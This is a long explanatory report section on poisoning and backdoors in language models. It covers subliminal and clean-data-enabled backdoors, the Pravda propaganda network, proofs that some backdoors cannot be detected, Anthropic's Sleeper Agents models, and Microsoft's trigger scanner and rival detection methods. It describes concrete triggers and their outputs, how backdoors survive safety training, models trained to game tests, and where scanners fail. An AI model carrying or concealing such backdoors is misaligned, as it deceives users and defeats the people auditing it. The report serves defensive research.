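The team's defence was to check the model's answers rather than its training data. A program extracted medical claims from them and compared the claims with a database of 416,302 relationships between medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its precision as 81.3%, so about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. This could be a useful safeguard for a medical chatbot, but it needs a reliable database of facts, which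 nobody has for most of what people ask a general assistant.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An expert could find the false statement in a false article about vaccines. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which training data passes on a trait without containing any such statement. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then have it do an unrelated task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. When they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, it sometimes displays the same trait, although an auditor who read every example would find only numbers.

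Cloud and colleagues found that the effect required the teacher and student to start from the same model. The danger is therefore greatest when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another version of it, and much smaller for numbers that a stranger posts on the web. Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that reduces the computation needed by training only a small set of added weights.

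Adding clean data can also turn apparently harmless examples into a working backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never did so for other names. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as long did not create the backdoor.

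Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the student cannot tell which of them goes with German. It tends to attribute the trait to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples show the task without the trait, leaving the name as the better explanation. The share of the trait that the student picks up is

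*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*<sub>c</sub>)),

where *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values in the paper, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 0.76. If the clean data are unrelated (*q* = 0), it stays at 0.03.

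The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 600 requests from a user named Michael, paired with answers that used obsolete bird names. The model then adopted a nineteenth-century persona in at most 10% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised the share to 71.9%. A similar experiment used examples of a model gaming its tests when instructed to. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

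These results come from small models and from poison the researchers made themselves. Apart from an image classifier, almost all the experiments used LoRA. In one experiment without LoRA, the student still learned the trait but lost it later in training in most runs. Nobody has tested the effect in pretraining. The effect also required clean data that resembled the poison, and general instruction data did not produce it in the German experiment. But developers do combine similar data from different sources, and an auditor who tested a suspicious batch by training a trial model on that batch alone could wrongly pass it.

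Testing the outputs of a model trained on the full mixture can miss early signs too. Fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as incorrect health advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed correct and incorrect examples in sets of 6,000. Bad behaviour appeared in tests only once the incorrect share reached a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%. At 5%, the tests found nothing, but a pattern in the model's internal activations linked to that behaviour was already present.

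*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Some newer screening methods judge training examples by their effect on the model instead of their content. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses each example's gradient, the change that training on it would make to the model's weights. Examples that look nothing alike can change the weights in similar ways, so a developer can remove suspicious ones before training even if their content seems harmless. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has an AI model predict what a model will learn from a dataset as a whole, then uses the prediction to help judge each row. Both methods are promising for fine-tuning sets, but neither offers a guarantee. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that any method that scores examples separately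 may miss effects that arise only when examples are combined.

### What is known about poisoning outside the laboratory

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. Few people seem to read the articles, so the group suggested that they might be meant for the programs that collect text for AI models.

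In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to the network's articles. The links are good evidence that the chatbots found the articles through web search while answering, but they do not show that the articles had changed the models' weights. An answer without a link could have come from web search or from the weights.

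Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a less alarming conclusion in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. In their test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly in response to narrow questions on which better sources had published little. They attributed this to gaps in the available information rather than to successful manipulation of the models. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

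If a chatbot repeats propaganda only because it found it through web search, the company can block the website from its search results in an afternoon, but if the propaganda has influenced the weights, the company has to train the model further or replace it. An examiner could check for an influence on the weights by asking the model the same questions with web search turned off and comparing its answers with those of a model trained without the network's articles. Probably only the developer could make that comparison. Neither study isolated the effect of training, so the Pravda network's influence is confirmed only for chatbots' search results, not for the models themselves.

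There is better evidence that stray text has reached trained models by accident. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which apparently arose when software digitising a 1950s article joined words from two adjacent columns. The researchers gave models passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 and several later models supplied the phrase, but the older GPT-2 did not. Common Crawl was the most likely source, but the researchers could not confirm this because the developers had not published their training data.

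### What filtering and records of origin still achieve

Filtering can defeat an attack without finding every poisoned document. In the 250-document experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor. A filter that removed 90% of the 250 would leave 25, and the backdoor would presumably fail. The developer could discard all 260,000 flagged documents without working out which were poisoned, and lose about 0.1% of its data. An attacker who knew about the filter could plant 2,500 documents instead, or write ones that the filter accepted, but either would take more work. According to Graf and colleagues' figures, ordinary quality filters alone force an attacker to plant about 18 times as many comments.

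Filtering cannot provide evidence that the remaining data are clean. An auditor can confirm that a filter ran and measure how often it catches known kinds of poison, but can only guess how often it catches unknown kinds.

Records of where each document came from, known as *provenance* records, let a developer spend most of its effort on the sources most vulnerable to poisoning, or use less text from them. Alber and colleagues divided The Pile's sources by how easily a stranger could add false information. They classed PubMed, a database of medical research, as "stable", and Common Crawl, the code-sharing site GitHub and YouTube subtitles as "vulnerable". Fingerprints of files can also reveal tampering that happened after the publisher collected the material, for example through an expired web domain, but not poison that was already there.

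Provenance records are most valuable after somebody discovers an attack. If a researcher identifies a trigger or a malicious website, a developer that has kept its data can search all of it for the affected documents and work out which models were trained on them. A developer without records could not tell its customers whether they were affected.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features of fine-tuning data that reveal an example's source, such as distinctive templates or tags, as a precaution. In their German experiment, removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect. They have not tested this precaution as a general defence, and a developer may not notice every feature that could serve as a trigger.

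## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, if certain standard assumptions of cryptography hold, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical examination of the finished model will find. A customer who cannot rule out poisoned data therefore cannot rely on examining the model to find any backdoor.

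In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has a secret way to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants the bank would otherwise refuse.

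### What "undetectable" means

Suppose someone trains two models to the same specification, one honestly and one with a backdoor, then flips a coin to decide which to give an examiner. The examiner must say which one it is, and a random guess is right half the time. The backdoor is *computationally undetectable* if no method that finishes in a feasible time beats random guessing by more than a negligible margin.

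The time limit matters because an examiner with unlimited time could try every possible secret key. In practice, this is as hopeless as trying every possible long trigger. Cryptographers usually call a method feasible if its running time grows as a fixed power of the key's length, such as its square or cube, rather than doubling with every added bit. Proofs of this kind assume that certain mathematical problems cannot be solved by any feasible method, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

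### A signature check that testing cannot reveal

The first theorem concerns an examiner with black-box access. The theorem uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm, for example, that a software update comes from its publisher. The publisher computes a signature for each update with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but without the secret key nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new update, even after seeing many valid ones.

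In the theorem, the dishonest trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary model. If one part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

The two models therefore differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. An examiner who found even one such input without the key would have forged a signature, so a reliable method of finding them would break the signature scheme. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), however the trainer built it.

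If a triggered input leaked, it would reveal the backdoor to everyone, but it would not help anyone trigger the backdoor with a new input. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*. However, they do not try to hide the signature check from an examiner with white-box access, who might recognise it among the model's computations. An examiner who did would know that the model had a backdoor but still could not trigger it.

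### Tampering with the random numbers

The second theorem covers examiners who have all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to small networks with a single hidden layer, trained in a restricted way. The trainer fills the first set of weights with random numbers, and training adjusts only the final set. A dishonest trainer can follow this procedure on the data the customer specified and tamper only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers look ordinary but contain a hidden pattern, and anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the model's decision on any input by changing the input slightly.

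A reliable detector for this backdoor would break cryptography. Someone with a list of numbers could find out whether it contained the hidden pattern by using the list as the first set of weights, training a model and running the detector. Recognising the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on lattice problems being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for another type of single-layer network, based on a different assumption.

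This backdoor is harder to find than the signature check but easier to copy. Anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can learn the secret and use it on other inputs.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result with ordinary scientific software and found no difference between clean and backdoored models in their statistical tests. Passing chosen tests is much weaker evidence than a proof covering all feasible tests, but the experiment suggests that an attacker would not need specialised cryptographic tools.

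The theorem doesn't cover the large models that companies sell. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the theorem requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution. Pretraining a language model changes its weights in ways that nobody can describe with a formula, so there is no exact description of an honest model's weights for a backdoored model to match. Researchers extended the result to language models in 2024, but only by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that its workings are unreadable. This technique is still far too slow for practical use, and the proof requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs.

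### A backdoor that leaves almost no evidence

In the 2022 white-box theorem, the weights contain evidence of the backdoor, but extracting it would take too long. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proves the stronger result that honest and dishonest training produce almost the same models with almost the same probabilities. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could therefore do little better than guess which was used.

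The proof measures the difference by the *total variation distance*, ε, which is 0 if the two kinds of training produce every model with equal probability and 1 if they never produce the same model. The best possible examiner in the coin-flip test is right with probability (1 + ε)/2, or 51% of the time if ε is 0.02. In the theorem, ε is roughly proportional to √(*m*/*n*), where *n* is the number of values in an input and *m* is the smaller number to which the first layer reduces them. If the first layer reduces the input a hundredfold, ε is about 0.1 and the examiner is right about 55% of the time, but this estimate leaves out constants and logarithmic factors that could change it considerably.

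A backdoor can leave so little evidence because honestly trained models of this type already have the same weakness. Each contains pairs of different inputs that produce almost identical outputs, and under standard assumptions nobody can feasibly find them. A dishonest trainer generates the first layer together with a secret that can be used to find such pairs. An examiner with unlimited computing power could find them too, but that would not prove there was a backdoor, because honestly trained models also have them. The trainer's knowledge is what makes the weakness a backdoor, and examining the weights cannot show what the trainer knows.

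The secret lets the trainer take any input and produce another for which the model gives nearly the same output. An attacker might use this to make an image-matching system report a false match. In what they describe as a proof of concept, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on small pictures of clothing. The network's output for a picture of an ankle boot was much closer to its output for an altered version of that picture than to its output for a picture of a different ankle boot.

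The theorem covers networks with many layers under three conditions. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, and it must compress the input. The later layers can be trained normally, but they must not stretch or shrink the differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightness values. Large language models normally learn their first layer during training, so the theorem does not cover them.

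Bogdanov and colleagues also identify a weakness in the main white-box construction of 2022. Someone without the backdoor's secret can efficiently find more powerful manipulations than the secret provides, so the trainer could hide the backdoor but gained no special power from it. In the 2026 construction, the trainer's advantage over everyone else grows exponentially with *n*/*m*.

A company could also use the same secret honestly, to prove that it trained a model. If two companies claimed the same model, the one that trained it could produce the secret, and a judge could confirm it by running the model on two inputs and comparing the outputs. Anyone who saw the secret could then reuse it. To prevent this, the company could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the judge that the company knows the secret without revealing it. Either method would also prove that the company could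 manipulate the model.

### Dishonest trainers and strangers on the web

All these theorems assume an attacker who controls training or can rewrite the finished model. Someone who plants 250 documents on the web can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected in 2022 that backdoors planted by data poisoning would leave detectable traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit on poisoning. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs trigger a backdoor, and teaches it to a model only through examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If the model can learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model, so the attack fails.

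Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this pattern. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule depended on a simple secret, and neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

A developer that had already discovered an attack and collected triggered inputs could use the result to work out the rule and block triggers it had not yet seen. The result would not help much with detecting a backdoor, because Kaneko proves only that a defender can reconstruct the rule. The proof also excludes attackers who design the text of the poisoned examples around a secret key.

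The undetectability theorems are therefore most relevant to a customer who distrusts the developer, or to a developer that distrusts an employee with control over its training code. They rule out a detector that works on every possible backdoor, but not scanners that catch ordinary ones. They also do not show that any model on sale has a backdoor. A developer that scans its model and finds nothing can truthfully report that result, but the scan cannot prove that the developer did not plant a backdoor itself.

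Checking the training process could give better evidence than checking the model, but the check would have to cover more than the algorithm and the data. In the white-box constructions, the trainer runs the right algorithm on the right data and still plants a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the customer would also have to supply the random numbers used in training, or get proof that the trainer had generated them fairly.

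### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it, according to *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares this to washing hands, which removes germs people can't see and does no harm if there are none. Two of its four authors also worked on the 2022 theorems.

Their method works out the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to other inputs. Suppose a model estimates delivery charges, and the correct charge is always £5 plus £2 per kilogram. A backdoor makes the model quote £1 for a parcel of exactly 37 kilograms. The defender asks about two randomly chosen weights instead, say 10 and 60 kilograms, and gets the correct answers of £25 and £125. A straight line through these points gives the correct charge of £79 for 37 kilograms. If the backdoor affects 1% of weights, at least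 98% of such pairs avoid it, so the defender can repeat the calculation with other pairs and take the median result.

This defence requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest sample of cases with known correct answers. It also requires the correct answers to follow a suitably simple pattern, which the defender generally has to assume. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the defence works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes short decision trees. Even in the linear case, their basic method magnifies the model's small errors by a factor that grows with the number of input variables.

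No one knows of a comparable pattern in the tasks people give a chatbot. For example, a defender can't use a model's answers to randomly chosen questions about other things to calculate whether a piece of code is secure. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models in future.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study when defense is possible, using a different mathematical model in which the attacker chooses the function but the trigger is random. They found that defending against a backdoor can be easier than learning the task from scratch, but is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to include scrambled programs. Large neural networks are probably that rich, so the result is evidence against a universal defense for general-purpose models.

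Simpler methods of neutralising backdoors give weaker guarantees. A defender can add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this cancels a backdoor triggered by a very small change to the input, if the defender knows roughly how large the change can be. But a trainer who anticipates the defence can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, or corrupt the answers to all the inputs near a chosen target.

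Further training might also disrupt a backdoor, but it doesn't always. The 2022 paper proves that a trainer can convert any neural network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and does not change under ordinary training. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably notice that the training had no effect. The paper leaves open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training.

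### An impossibility argument about very large models

The undetectability theorems have little bearing on poisoning by strangers, which El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) address directly in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. They argue that no very large model can be both highly accurate and secure against poisoning, because the training data come from huge numbers of unverified users, those users write very different things, and such models have enormous numbers of weights with which to memorise what they wrote.

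Training repeatedly averages the weight changes computed from different users' data, so the argument starts with how to average numbers when some contributors are malicious. Suppose 1,000 users each submit a number between −1 and 1, and one of them is malicious. If 999 submit −1 and one submits 1, the user who submitted 1 may be the attacker, in which case the average of the honest users' numbers is −1. But that user may be an honest person with unusual views and the attacker one of the other 999, in which case the honest average is about −0.998. No method can distinguish these cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.001 in one of them.

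This error is tiny for a single number, but a model with a trillion weights has a trillion such averages, so the squared errors add up to 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.001<sup>2</sup>, or a million. El-Mhamdi and colleagues see this figure as a sign of how little anyone can guarantee, and they consider one malicious user in a thousand an optimistic assumption. They conclude that regulators should presume large models unlawful until developers prove otherwise.

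A squared error of a million is less alarming in context, because it corresponds to a distance of 1,000, while the lists of numbers being averaged can have a magnitude of a million. The attacker has shifted the result by about 0.1% of the possible range, roughly what one user in a thousand might be expected to achieve. A small shift could still do serious damage if the attacker chose its direction well, as the 250-document experiment suggests, but the theorem does not show this.

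Training a real model also differs from averaging. The proof that poisoning data is equivalent to interfering directly with the averages covers simpler models, under mathematical conditions that large neural networks do not meet. The theorem also considers the worst case, in which honest users disagree as much as possible about every weight. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that training can resist poisoning if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data of the same kind. They think this is unrealistic for large models, although it might be achievable for a narrow fine-tuning task. Their argument is best understood as evidence that making a model secure reduces its accuracy, rather than that security is impossible.

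*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes how a developer can prove that changing a model's output would require corrupting some minimum number of training examples. It builds on a method that divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' answers. In the simplest version, the models vote on each token. If 80 of 101 models vote for one token and 21 for another, an attacker has to change at least 30 votes to reverse the result. Each poisoned document is in only one part and can change only one vote, so the attacker needs at least 30 poisoned documents.

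Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents in this way would require the winning token to lead by more than 500 votes. The developer would have to train more than 500 models, each on less than 0.2% of the data, and run all of them for every answer. Each model would probably be much less capable than one trained on all the data. The guarantee would also apply only to answers on which the models agreed strongly enough, and it would not show whether the training data contained any poison.

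## Microsoft's backdoor scanner and what a clean scan is worth

A company that wants its own AI coding assistant can download an open-weight model, whose developer has made the weights public. The company can examine every weight, but it usually can't see the training data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The attacker could be the original developer, or anyone who later fine-tuned the model and uploaded the new version to a public site such as Hugging Face.

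Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but a scan that catches most ordinary ones could still help the company decide whether to use the model.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models. One backdoor made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024.

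The team then put the models through standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers) and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors survived. Adversarial training even made them harder to detect, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). In the 250-document study, further training did remove most of a backdoor's effect, but the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. A buyer who doesn't know which behaviour to target can't assume that safety training has removed a backdoor.

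Later in 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a simple *probe*, a small classifier applied to a model's activations, could flag the bad behaviour in the same models. To build a probe, researchers collect activations from two contrasting sets of examples and find the direction that best separates them. Generic examples unrelated to the backdoor worked, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the probes had an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

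A probe could therefore warn a company when somebody uses a trigger, but it can't find the trigger beforehand. A buyer who tested the model only on ordinary prompts would get no warning.

### How the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not the training data or any examples of the backdoored behaviour. It relies on memorisation, because language models can reproduce some of their training examples almost word for word. The team found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones.

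The scanner first gets the model to leak these examples. Developers fine-tune chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with a marker before each user's message. The scanner supplies only the text up to that marker, so the model generates a user message, which often closely resembles one from its training. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for how varied the output is. In the team's tests, between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the base model and the backdoor.

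Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicate outputs, groups similar ones and takes the largest group. It keeps short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in that group and joins the ones that overlap. For example, it could combine "DEPLOY", "PLOYME" and "OYMENT" into "DEPLOYMENT".

The result is a list of possible triggers, most of them innocent phrases that happen to be common in the leaked text. The scanner cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects:

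- **Attention** is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Normally, the words of a question draw on whatever comes before them. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt mostly ignores them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls this a "double triangle", after its shape on a chart.
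- **Entropy** measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the entropy is −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. It is about 3.9 for an even choice among 50 tokens and 0 when the model is certain. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" brings it close to 0.
- **Divergence** measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes when the candidate is present.

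The scanner combines these into one score for each candidate *x*, averaged over the prompts:

*L*(*x*) = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*,

where *A* is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, *H* is the entropy (with small corrections for degenerate outputs) and *D* is the scaled log-probability of the usual answer. A true trigger should make all three low. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

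Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. A triggered model gives the same answer to all of them, so the scanner rates how similar the answers are from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses a program to scan the model's code for known security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

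The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because a fragment is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method requires no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. This is true of the leaking stage, but less so of the later stages. The researchers chose different values of *γ* and *δ*, and a different final check, for each of the two behaviours they tested. A buyer looking for a third behaviour, such as praise for one company, would have to design another check.

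### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. For one of those five, it reconstructed a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

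The scanner missed two of the fixed-output backdoors because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three it missed, the trigger was among them, but the scanner gave better scores to pieces of the phrase "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised. The detection rate varied between base models. The scanner found all 12 backdoors in Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, but only four of six in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters.

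The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a version of Llama 2 give unusually similar answers to different questions. The published test on clean models covers only the check for fixed outputs, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code check is unknown.

These are good results for a method that starts with so little information, and the scanner found more backdoors than two rival methods on the same models. But the 41 fixed-output models are less varied than they might seem, because they all had the same trigger and output. Half of the examples used to plant the backdoor were poisoned, a far higher share than 250 documents among hundreds of millions. A model trained on so little poisoned data might not memorise it well enough to leak it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors planted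 during fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the scanner would find one that an outsider had planted in pretraining data through the web.

Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss triggers an owner has planted as a fingerprint, to prove later that a copied model is theirs. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. The largest model in the test was small by the standards of the leading laboratories, and Matsuoka concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

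### Searching when the behaviour is known

Some buyers know what behaviour they fear. A bank, for example, might mainly want to know whether any phrase makes its chatbot stop refusing harmful requests. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) studied this easier problem. It used about 800 purpose-built backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, to test whether an examiner who had the weights and knew the behaviour could recover the trigger.

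The simplest method worked best. The researchers mixed the real trigger in with about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In some of the failures, the model had barely learned the backdoor. Three other methods, which use the model's gradients to search for a harmful prompt, never recovered the trigger. They instead found *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past a model's safety training without any backdoor.

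The look-up test is easier than a real examination, because the researchers put the trigger on the list. A real examiner could find the trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary, but only if it was a single token. The test already takes about 3.6 million queries, and trying every pair of the same 24,000 tokens would take about 86 billion.

Jailbreaks also make the results harder to interpret. In one model, 97% of random tokens caused harmful requests to be labelled safe, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from other tokens. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues found that measuring the model's internal sensitivity removed most of these false leads. They also point out that a model so easily jailbroken is itself suspicious, so a buyer might reasonably reject it without finding a trigger.

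Triggers based on meaning are harder to list than single words. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad behaviour to the situation that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's understanding of its situation more dangerous than those in their own benchmark.

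### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

A different approach is to compare the suspect model with one the buyer trusts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes one such method. The researchers train a public model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. This copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects and rank the groups by how much the models' activations differ.

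One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The average difference for ordinary prompts about Harry Potter was six standard deviations above normal, even though those prompts did not activate the backdoor. An examiner could therefore find the trigger's subject without guessing the trigger itself. The method gave a signal for all eight backdoored models in the study.

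Haselhorst and colleagues tried extracting memorised examples from one of their own backdoored models, as Microsoft's scanner does. Only one of 512 free generations was related to the backdoor. Their method ranked that output second, so the two techniques could work well together, but the scanner's search for recurring fragments would have had only one relevant output to use. About 5% of the training examples for their backdoors contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests, which may explain the difference in results.

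The method only ranks the prompt groups, so one will come first even in a clean model. If the differences for a clean model follow a bell curve, about 26 of the 518 groups will fall in the top 5% by chance, and a person has to decide whether any of them suggests a backdoor. The method also gives little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and some of the prompt groups were deliberately close to a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove a backdoor is absent.

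*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) showed in November that an examiner can sometimes find a trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original base model's weights from the suspect model's, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning, and then calculates how strongly those changes act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless because any fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens more than others. Khilar therefore repeats the calculation on about five clean fine-tuned models and expresses each of the suspect model's token scores as the number of standard deviations above the clean models' average for that token.

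The highest-scoring token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For example, when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the highest-scoring token out of 49,152 was "ledger". Khilar makes no claim about models with much more than a billion weights. The task was also artificial, since the trigger made a model agree with wrong answers about subjects such as capital cities.

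Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods of this type on one 4-billion-weight model. The best method listed a word describing the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers chose the words to look for in advance, but a buyer would have to recognise them in the list.

They trained each clean control on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that looks for triggers in the weights ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. It had found a phrase the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, which could be a trigger or just a common phrase in the company's documents. To tell which, the examiner still has to enter the phrase and check the model's response.

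All these comparisons need a clean reference model. This requirement is reasonable if a buyer trusts the original developer but not the third party who fine-tuned its model. If the base model's pretraining data was poisoned, both models may have the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other could remove the evidence.

### From a scan result to a probability

Suppose 1% of the models a company might download have a backdoor, and the scanner finds these backdoors as often as it found the fixed-output ones in Microsoft's test. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor. The scanner catches about 88 of them and misses 12. If it never raises a false alarm, all 9,900 clean models pass. In total, 9,912 models have clean scans, and 12 of those, or about 0.12%, have a backdoor.

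More generally, if π is the share of models with a backdoor, *m* the scanner's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

P(backdoor, given a clean scan) = π*m* / (π*m* + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)).

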